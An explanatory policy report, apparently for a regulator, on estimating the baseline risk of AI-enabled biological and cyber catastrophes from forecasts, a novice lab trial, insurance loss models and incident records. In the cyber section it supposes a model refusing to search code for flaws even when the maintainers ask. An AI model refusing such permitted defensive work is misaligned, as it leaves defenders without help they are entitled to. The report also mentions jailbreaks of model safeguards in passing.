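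Updating a model's probabilities does not add paths to disaster that nobody listed. Fault trees and networks can include a "leak" term to account for such paths, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. The agency could choose a higher value, but it would have no data to support one and would probably have to rely on the surveys and forecasts that the model was supposed to improve on.

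## Biological misuse: expert forecasts and a laboratory trial

Researchers have more of the evidence needed for a risk model of biological misuse than for any other AI danger. They can draw on past attacks and accidents, two sets of expert forecasts, and a randomized trial in which novices did laboratory work with and without AI. These sources conflict on how much AI adds to the risk, which is the part of the risk an AI rule can do most to reduce.

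### Attacks and accidents on record

Terrorists who try to obtain biological weapons usually fail. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) cites a database in which 26 of 130 such attempts succeeded. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, failed with several biological agents, and turned to the nerve gas sarin. The FBI suspected an American anthrax researcher of mailing the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, but anthrax does not spread from person to person.

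Accidents may have done far more damage. Anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people. Righetti also lists the 1977 influenza pandemic as a possible accidental release. By common estimates, that pandemic killed several hundred thousand people.

This record is weak evidence of how often large events happen. If the yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic had been 0.3 percent since 1945, the chance of seeing none in 80 years would be 79 percent. At 1.5 percent a year, it would still be 30 percent. The absence of such an epidemic therefore favors the lower rate by a factor of less than three. If an agency also counts accidents, the estimate depends on whether a laboratory caused the 1977 pandemic, which is disputed. If one did, there has been one event in 80 years, or about 1.3 percent a year. Otherwise, there may have been none.

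Even the number of attempts is uncertain. Public sources list about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. To estimate how many science graduates might try to start an epidemic, Righetti looked for past plotters who might have chosen a contagious virus if they had been able to make one. This method gave an estimate of about one attempt per 100 million people per year. A comparison with plots against US presidents gave a rate ten times as high.

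### The July 2025 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a study from July 2025. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then revised their forecasts assuming that AI had reached various capabilities by early 2026.

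| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers. In the second and third rows, the median forecast is lower for a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza than for one in which AI does well on a test, although the first sounds much more dangerous. An agency should give little weight to differences of this size.

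The experts assumed two policies at once when they lowered their estimate of the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, a reduction of about two-thirds. One required developers to keep the most capable models closed and to make them resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The other required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The frontier rule covers only AI developers, so the agency cannot credit it with the whole reduction.

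AI met the condition in the table's second row almost immediately. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

Later forecasts do not support the risk of 1.5 percent a year that the study now implies if taken literally. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters and specialists that the same institute ran after Active Site, a research nonprofit, approached it in August 2025. By then o3 had passed the virology test, but the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 percent. The new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage,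 which should, if anything, have raised the forecast.

Some participants may not have known about o3's result. Others may have decided that the test meant less than they had thought once AI had passed it. Either way, people did not raise their forecasts as much as the earlier study implied they would, so the agency should not simply replace 0.3 percent with 1.5 percent. The 0.3 percent figure is also uncertain, because a quarter of the 77 participants gave 0.005 percent or less and a quarter gave 1 percent or more.

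### Righetti's model

Righetti tried to calculate the risk from its parts. The model covers attacks by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organization, and includes only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. That threshold is a tenth of the Forecasting Research Institute's, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

The model compares the current risk with the risk in a future where AI crosses two thresholds. AI would have to raise the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points, and help them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges considers satisfactory. In the table, an arrow marks each input that Righetti changed for that future. The last row is the product of the inputs.

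| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed in the real world | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.01 → 0.02 per million |
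| Attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

The last row sums to 0.008 attacks a year now, or about one every 120 years, and 0.057 with AI. Righetti assumes that one attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is about 0.16 percent now and 1.1 percent with AI. Righetti's own simulation, which draws each input from a range, gives 0.15 and 1.05 percent.

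In this model, the 150,000 biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk today. With AI, science graduates account for 60 percent because there are so many of them. The part a trial can measure, the 10-point gain in graduates' laboratory success, would by itself raise the yearly probability only to about 0.5 percent. The other two-thirds of the increase depends on the assumptions that AI would also help the other groups and that people would be twice as willing to try something more likely to work.

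Righetti converts the probabilities into 2,000 expected deaths a year now and 14,000 with AI. At $8.75 million per life, the additional 12,000 deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion a year. These figures are the midpoints of the simulated results, but a cost-benefit analysis should use averages. Righetti's average epidemic kills 2.5 million people, so a 1.05 percent annual probability with AI implies about 26,000 expected deaths a year, not 14,000. On the same basis, the increase due to AI is over 22,000 deaths a year.

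The 12,000 deaths are also a worldwide figure. If everyone faced the same risk, only about 500 of them would be in the United States. Preventing those 500 would be worth around $5 billion a year at $10 million each, which is still a very large potential benefit for a rule.

An agency would need to do some work on the model before publishing it. Righetti's tables label the 67 and 26 percent figures as the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses them as the share who succeed. The one-in-five estimate for the chance of an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and Righetti left out some of the reasoning because it is sensitive, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

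Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year, a somewhat smaller increase than Righetti's. They had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, which probably brought their answers closer together. Even so, some of them gave 90 percent ranges that did not overlap.

### The Active Site trial

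Until recently, nobody had good evidence on the laboratory step. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) described the existing research as young, often speculative and limited in its methods. Active Site's trial, which Righetti helped lead, was a direct response to that kind of criticism.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 used the internet without AI, and 77 used the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models included o3, which had matched the virologists, and all had their biosecurity filters off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the main steps of making a virus.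 Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2 percent) did so.

The trial had only nine successes, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that interval, about 17 percent of novices would succeed with AI, roughly 10 points more than without it. So the trial makes a gain as large as Righetti's threshold unlikely but does not quite exclude it. Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, and they estimate the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

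AI seemed to help with parts of the work. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the other group. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the interval is again consistent with no effect.

Novices gain much more from AI when answering questions than when doing laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised their accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. An agency that relied on such tests would expect a far larger effect than the laboratory trial found.

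One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models were frequently wrong, for example about which materials to use. The two explanations have different implications for the baseline. Better models would do little to improve a novice's manual skills, but they would give fewer wrong answers, as Rodriguez and colleagues found 2026 models already do.

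### How the trial changed forecasts

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 participants to predict them. The median forecast was a 12 percent success rate without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, while superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 percent. The specialists who best understood the work greatly overestimated how many beginners could do it, which is a reason for agencies to be cautious about using specialists' estimates in a risk model.

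Three months after the first survey, 65 of the participants learned the results and forecast the risk of an outbreak again. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

The forecasts fell by only a third after this surprise, probably because they cover every outbreak that people cause, including laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists. A trial with novices has little bearing on either. Many participants had also given low forecasts to begin with, so they had little AI risk to subtract.

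Survey participants also forecast the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial had a different result. Their median forecast was 0.7 percent if 25 percent of the people in the trial succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, and 1.3 percent if half succeeded. The July 2025 experts gave a similar forecast, 1.25 percent, for a world in which half of non-experts could make influenza. The two surveys' forecasts are therefore fairly close on the risk that would follow a large gain in laboratory skill, and the main open question is whether AI provides such a gain.

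### Newer models and trained people

The trial tested models that are now well over a year old. In an essay for METR (2026), a member of the trial team reports that four new frontier models came out while it was running and recommends a new trial about every six months. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site commits to repeating the study, but no results from a repeat with 2026 models appear to have come out.

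Parry and colleagues' participants expected that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low. Experts had been wrong by more than five years about the virology test, and participants made these forecasts just after seeing a poor result. People are also getting better at using AI, and in the trial 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong.

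The trial cost $1.9 million, about a thirtieth of the $60 million that the frontier rule in the earlier example would cost companies each year. An agency with a research budget could fund a repeat before proposing the rule, and the result would narrow the range of defensible estimates more than another survey would.

Repeating the trial with novices would still leave out trained people. In Righetti's model, if AI doubled the success rate of only biologists with PhDs, the yearly probability would rise from 0.16 to 0.28 percent. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents already let experts test many more designs. The METR essay calls for trials with expert teams but warns that they would be harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define for new research.

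The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could bias its results in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or avoid the police, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home. A determined attacker might keep going for a year, although Righetti estimates that only about 8 percent of those who put in a month's effort would last that long.

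### Which part of the risk a rule could change

The no-rule baseline includes all biological risk, but safeguards on AI mostly affect the part that AI adds. None of the published figures fully separates that part from the rest. Righetti's 0.15 percent comes closest to a background risk without AI, but it leaves out accidents, states and organized groups. The 0.3 percent forecasts include accidents and whatever help participants expected AI to give by 2028. Subtracting one from the other would therefore not isolate the risk that AI adds. The agency can instead take the difference between two forecasts that the same people made under different assumptions about AI.

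Suppose that a typical epidemic of this kind would kill 1 million people, including 40,000 in the United States, for a US loss of $400 billion. Suppose also that half of the attackers who needed AI would use foreign or already downloaded models, which the frontier rule could not affect, and that the rule's safeguards would stop half of the rest. The rule would then remove a quarter of the risk that AI adds.

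| Risk added by AI per year | Where the figure comes from | Benefit of the rule per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Invented, for a world in which AI helps very little | $50 million |
| 0.4% | Parry and colleagues, if a new trial finds a fivefold gain | $400 million |
| 0.9% | Righetti, if AI crosses both thresholds | $900 million |

At a cost of $60 million a year, the rule fails in the first row and passes easily in the others. The calculation does not use the background risk, so the result is the same whether experts put that risk at 0.1 or 1 percent. Righetti's figure assumes no new safeguards, so it is too high for a baseline in which developers keep adding them voluntarily.

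If developers' monitoring also prevented 5 percent of a 0.3 percent background risk of deliberate epidemics, it would add $60 million a year in benefits, enough by itself to cover the rule's cost. Neither the forecasters nor the trial measured how often monitoring would catch attackers who did not need AI, so the agency should list this benefit separately.

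## Cyber misuse: loss records, attack models and incidents

Unlike biological misuse, which has almost no past losses to count, cybercrime causes losses every day. The FBI and insurers record many of them, so an agency can measure routine cybercrime directly, but it still has to estimate the chance of one attack that disables thousands of organizations at once. The costliest attack so far did about $10 billion in damage worldwide, a tenth of the $100 billion in US losses that the agency might use as its middle endpoint.

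### What the FBI counts

Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of the 2025 total, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The total therefore mostly measures money lost to scams and is of little use for estimating the chance of an attack on hospitals or power grids.

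In 2025 the FBI counted AI-related scams for the first time. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses, about 4 percent of all reported losses. The average loss was about $40,000, compared with $21,000 for all complaints. The true share is probably higher, because victims of a well-written scam email often can't tell that AI wrote it.

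Many victims of cybercrime never report it. The FBI has also warned in past annual reports that its ransomware figures leave out lost business, wages and repairs, which are often the largest costs when criminals lock a company's computers and demand payment.

Another problem is that fraud moves money without destroying it. The 2003 Circular A-4 treats a payment from one American to another as a transfer, not a cost, but counts transfers from the United States to other countries as costs. The agency's estimate should therefore include money stolen by foreign gangs but exclude most of what domestic gangs steal.

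The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in 2026 how much these reported losses would grow.

| Median expert forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| If AI progress is rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Losses grew by about 27 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, and six more years at that rate would bring them to about $86 billion in 2031. Even the experts' forecast for rapid progress is below that figure, though they gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in that case.

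The two forecasts for 2031 are $24 billion apart. If the frontier rule prevented 1 percent of that difference, it would save $240 million a year, four times its assumed cost of $60 million. But 1 percent may be too high, because a scammer doesn't need a frontier model to write a convincing email.

### Losses that strike many victims at once

Suppose that 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $10 million to an attack. If the attacks are independent, about ten companies are hit in a typical year, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 use the same program, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance that attackers exploit a single flaw in it to hit every company, for a total loss of $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but an agency with 20 years of data on the second case would have an 82 percent chance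 of seeing no losses.

Real attacks fall between these extremes. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Insurers lost more than $3 billion, and *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*, published by Insurance Business, says NotPetya is still the benchmark for a cyber catastrophe.

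*Behind the Firewall* (2025), a study by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, describes several smaller events. In 2023, criminals exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, affecting about 2,620 organizations and causing insured losses preliminarily estimated at $500 million. A 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which handles payments for US medical providers, affected about 63,000 organizations, but the preliminary estimate of insured losses was $50 million. Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, later put its own costs from the attack that year at about $3.1 billion, so an agency that relied on insurance data would have missed nearly all of the damage.

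Widespread outages can also happen without an attacker. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers in July 2024. Insurers paid less than they had feared, partly because cyber policies usually cover an outage only after a waiting period of several hours.

### Reading a yearly probability from a loss curve

Because there have been so few large events, insurers rely on scenario models. A modeling company chooses a type of event, such as ransomware that spreads through a common program or the failure of a large cloud provider. It estimates how often the event happens, how many companies it reaches and how much each one loses. A computer uses these estimates to simulate thousands of years, then ranks the yearly losses to produce an exceedance curve. In 10,000 simulated years, the 50th-largest yearly loss is the "1-in-200-year" loss. The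 name is misleading because a loss at least that large has a 0.5 percent chance of occurring in any year, so two could occur in the same decade.

Guy Carpenter ran three commercial models on the 2024 cyber insurance market. The first two columns of figures below show its results for North America, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss | Yearly chance of losing $10 billion or more |
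|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $15.5 billion | $29.3 billion | more than 2% |
| Guidewire Cyence | $5.7 billion | $15.6 billion | about 0.9% |
| Moody's | $3.8 billion | $13.5 billion | about 0.7% |

On CyberCube's curve, $10 billion is less than the 1-in-50-year loss, so its yearly probability must be above 2 percent. On the other two curves it lies between the published points, and the agency has to assume a shape for the curve. A common choice for cyber losses is a power law, which falls slowly as losses grow:

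P(*L* ≥ *x*) = 0.02 × (*x*₅₀ / *x*)^*α*

Here *x*₅₀ is the 1-in-50-year loss, and *α* determines how quickly large losses become rare. For the curve to pass through the 1-in-200-year loss as well, *α* must equal ln 4 / ln(*x*₂₀₀ / *x*₅₀). For Cyence, that is about 1.38, and the chance of losing at least $10 billion is:

0.02 × (5.7 / 10)^1.38 ≈ 0.9%

A smaller *α* means a heavier tail. On Moody's curve *α* is about 1.1, so a loss twice as large is a little less than half as likely. On CyberCube's curve it is about 2.2, so a loss twice as large is less than a quarter as likely. Moody's has the lowest losses in the table, but their likelihood falls most slowly as losses grow. Two points are much too few to justify extending the curves, though extending them far enough would reverse the ranking.

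The models disagree because nobody has been able to test them on a catastrophe. Guy Carpenter says they depend heavily on expert judgment, especially about how many companies one event would reach. Coalition, a cyber insurer, cites tests in which some models' results changed by between −55 and +35 percent when the testers altered the input data, for example by removing companies' names. The range of estimates for a 1-in-200-year worldwide loss rose from $16–33 billion in Guy Carpenter's previous study to $20–46 billion, although no catastrophe occurred in between. Part of the increase came from companies buying more insurance, which raises insured losses even if attacks are no more common.

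Insurance prices can be an unreliable guide to the probability of a cyber catastrophe. Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* reports that modelers think one malware attack could cost insurers as much as a full year of cyber premiums worldwide. Yet the price of cyber reinsurance fell 32 percent at the January 2026 renewal, largely because reinsurers had more capital than they could use. An agency that inferred the risk from the price would have concluded that cyber catastrophes had become much less likely.

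These curves cover only insured losses. Cyber policies commonly exclude war and the failure of power or telecommunications networks, which are among the disasters most relevant to a frontier AI rule. The curves also combine all covered causes of loss, with no separate estimate for AI. An agency could use them to check whether its estimate of total cyber risk is plausible, but not to estimate how much of that risk AI adds.

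### Models of AI-assisted attacks

Older methods of measuring cyber risk fit AI poorly. Jackson and colleagues point out that the best-established one, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, was designed for human attackers whose abilities change slowly. It estimates the frequency of attacks, the target's vulnerability and the size of the loss, but not how a new AI ability would change them.

The six-step method of Murray and colleagues does trace this. In a companion report, their team at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack and found that AI increased the risk sometimes by making attacks succeed more often and sometimes by letting attackers reach more targets.

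Murray and colleagues describe a different approach, tried by Google DeepMind researchers. The researchers used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose typical attacks, then looked for bottlenecks, which are steps that take at least a tenth of an attacker's total resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps. Resources are easier to observe than probability, but an agency would still need to know how many more attacks would occur if each took fewer resources.

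*AI Wrote This Ransomware Crew's Tools. Stolen Passwords Got It In* (Hinton, 2026) describes a server that a ransomware group left open to the internet. AI had written the group's tools for about $7,216, and files on the server linked one member to at least 23 organizations in 14 countries. Every break-in that investigators could trace began with a weak or stolen password. AI had made the attacks cheaper to prepare, which could increase the number of attackers and attempts, but there is no sign that it made the initial break-ins more likely to succeed.

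Official tests mostly measure that kind of technical skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Models have improved considerably since that report. But test targets usually have no security staff trying to stop the attack, so an agency can't treat the success rate on a test as the success rate of real crimes.

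Cyber models are easier to check than biological ones because yearly losses can reveal a large error. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage when the records show no increase, which would be a good reason to review the model. This check works for routine crime, but if a model gives an event a yearly chance of 0.5 percent, a year without that event is almost no evidence for or against the estimate.

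### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, two flaws in the programming language PHP nearly tested the insurers' scenarios. PHP runs about 70 percent of websites whose programming language is known, and the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin 2026), security researchers found the flaws with the help of AI, and OpenAI said that AI had found them before attackers did.

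The researchers had planned to publish the details together with the fixes, but the details leaked early, as Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to October 17. Many people feared that criminals with AI would break into servers faster than owners could update them, and some organizations, including the BBC, temporarily limited access to their sites.

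Attack attempts soon ran into the millions, but by October 26 no one had reported mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers, whose setup made them easier to break into. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. An agency that recorded incidents from the first news reports would have counted that attack wrongly.

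A confirmed case followed two days later. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked attacker, apparently with help from AI, picked out 240 targets and took over 25 servers, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government. The breach was serious but very far from a catastrophe.

The most convincing explanation for the limited damage is that PHP servers differ so much. *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer, as saying that crashing a vulnerable server is easy but taking control of one is hard. An attack written for one version and setup fails on others. The example of the 1,000 companies therefore needs correcting, because a single attack may not work on every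 company that uses the same program.

Henriques also expects insurance claims to come weeks after the break-ins, because victims file when the ransom note arrives. Coalition sells cyber insurance and benefits when customers worry, but the rating agency AM Best also expects losses to emerge slowly. In late November, researchers disclosed another flaw that made the same line of attack possible again. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

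For the baseline, the agency could treat PHP2Shell as one race between attackers and defenders, which the defenders have so far won. One win is weak evidence, because defenders would have a 50% chance of winning the first race even if attackers would win half of all such races.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Both sides in the PHP case used AI, which allowed defenders to find the flaws and made attacks quicker to write. Hinton reports that researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, used AI to build a working attack in a week, which had once taken a top team months. If the attackers of October 17 learned about the flaws from the leak, the AI-assisted search led to the attacks as well as the fixes. If they had found the flaws themselves, the search came just in time.

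The argument that AI favors defenders starts from the limited number of serious flaws in software. Glyn Thoms of the insurance broker WTW says that AI is mostly speeding up the discovery of flaws that "may have existed for years". Once maintainers fix a flaw, every user can install the fix, while an attacker must adapt each attack to different systems. Maintainers can also check new code before they release it, when no attacker has seen it.

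The argument that attackers have the advantage is that finding a flaw does not fix it. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of PHP maintainers had known about one of the bugs for two years. Only about a third of identifiable PHP installations run versions that the October fixes cover. Moody's found that the median company it rates takes 87 days to fix half the flaws that attackers are known to be using. AI can write a fix in minutes, but a hospital may need weeks to test it on machines it can't switch off.

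The expert panel's median forecast of reported losses for 2031 is 52 percent higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, which suggests that the panel expects AI to help attackers more than defenders. But many panelists expected deception to be a main cause of those losses, and software updates cannot stop people from believing a fake voice. The forecast is therefore good evidence about fraud but much weaker evidence about an attack that spreads through a shared program.

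For that kind of attack, the answer may depend on how many flaws AI uncovers. As an invented example, suppose that researchers disclose two flaws as serious as PHP2Shell each year, and that each has a 2 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe. The yearly risk is about 4 percent. If AI raises the number of flaws to ten, the risk rises to about 18 percent. To keep it at 4 percent, faster fixes would have to cut the chance for each flaw to about 0.4 percent. With a smaller cut, AI could make every disclosure safer and still increase the total risk. After some years the old flaws would run out and the risk would fall, perhaps below where it started. A single trend line for 2028 to 2037 could miss both the rise and the fall.

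What the frontier rule can achieve also depends on whether AI raises or lowers the risk of cyberattacks. Suppose that without frontier AI there is a 0.1 percent chance per year of a cyberattack that costs the United States $100 billion, an expected loss of $100 million a year. If AI doubles the chance, it adds another $100 million a year, and the rule could prevent part of that. If AI halves the chance, it saves $50 million a year, and the rule could do harm by making it harder for defenders to use the best models, for example if a model refuses to search a program for flaws even when the program's maintainers ask.

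The evidence does not show which of these cases is more accurate, so the agency should calculate the cyber part of its baseline both ways. In the case where AI reduces the risk, the agency should count any loss of defensive help as a cost of the rule.

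## Accidents, near misses and the absence of a catastrophe so far

In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, no publicly known event appears to have met even the lowest endpoint suggested for the frontier rule, which is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in the United States. This record is evidence from actual events rather than forecasts, but four years is a very short time in which to observe a rare event.

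### What four quiet years rule out

Drug researchers face the same problem when nobody in a trial has a serious side effect. If an event has probability *p* each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of *p* that would leave only a 5 percent chance of seeing nothing:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

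*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the "rule of three". If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has the side effect, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. For smaller ones, researchers can use an exact formula like the one in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. With four years it gives:

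1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

The record of four years without a catastrophe cannot by itself exclude a yearly probability as high as 50 percent. At 16 percent a year, there would still be an even chance of four such years. An agency would have to wait about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper limit on the yearly probability down to 1 in 1,000.

An agency that wants a best estimate instead of a limit can use Bayes' rule. The simplest version starts by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After *n* years without an event, the average estimate is:

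1 / (*n* + 2)

After four years without a catastrophe, this method puts the probability of one in the next year at 1 in 6, or about 17 percent, and the probability of one within the next ten years at two-thirds. Hardly anyone would accept that result, which comes from the starting assumption that the yearly probability averages 50 percent. With a comparable starting distribution that averages 1 in 1,000, four years without a catastrophe lower the estimate only to 1 in 1,004. In the range that matters for the frontier rule, the agency's estimate would therefore be almost identical to its starting assumption.

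### Why the rate is not constant

Both calculations assume that the yearly probability was the same in 2023 as in 2026 and will not change. Models have become much more capable since 2023, and far more people use them, often as agents that act on their own. These changes raise the probability, while better safeguards lower it if developers keep them. The upper limit for 2027 depends heavily on which effect is stronger.

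| Yearly rate of catastrophe since 2023 | Upper limit on the probability in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Halves every year | 10% |
| Stays constant | 53% |
| Doubles every year | 96% |

Counting conversations instead of years still leaves an upper limit on annual risk that is too high to be useful. If people have had *N* conversations with AI without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the probability of catastrophe is 3/*N* per conversation, which is tiny. But if they have another *N* conversations in 2027, the upper limit for that year is three expected catastrophes.

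### What incident databases count

Small incidents are much more common than catastrophes, so they might reveal a trend sooner. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known public collections. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents when the paper was written. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors sort them into incidents. The OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. It uses language models to sort news stories automatically, and stories about the same event that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries.

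That difference greatly affects counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

An incident reaches these databases only if somebody notices the harm, recognizes that AI played a part and reports it publicly. Sudden, shocking failures in English-speaking countries are the most likely to be recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) warns that slow harms are probably undercounted and that a single product can generate many entries. Developers' incident reports would help, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyze reports that companies keep internal.

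Rising counts can also reflect wider use. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US chatbot conversations with a harmful response about suicide or self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Total conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60 to 33 percent. These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data to other companies' chatbots. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams are much closer to the frontier rule's subject, but the researchers could not establish a trend for them with the same method, partly because failed attacks go unreported.

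Even with a perfect count of incidents, the agency would need the severity distribution, meaning the share of incidents at each size of loss, to estimate a catastrophe rate. Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents a year that cost at least $1 million each, and that larger losses follow a power law with exponent *α*, as in the cyber insurance example.

| *α* | Share of incidents that reach $1 billion | Expected frequency |
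|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | One a year |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | One every 32 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | One every 1,000 years |

The same 1,000 incidents are consistent with all three rows. News stories rarely report losses consistently enough to estimate *α*, and large disasters may have different causes from small ones. For example, a thousand lawsuits over bad chatbot advice would be of very little use in estimating the chance of an engineered epidemic.

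### How nuclear regulators score near misses

Nuclear regulators also have few disasters to count, so they learn from near misses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004).

Plant operators report safety-related events to the NRC, and its staff pick out the ones that might have led to an accident. If an event could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the staff use a risk model of that plant to calculate the probability of reactor core damage, given what had already failed. If safety equipment was broken but wasn't needed, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally sets the threshold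 for a precursor at 1 in a million, and calls an event "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000.

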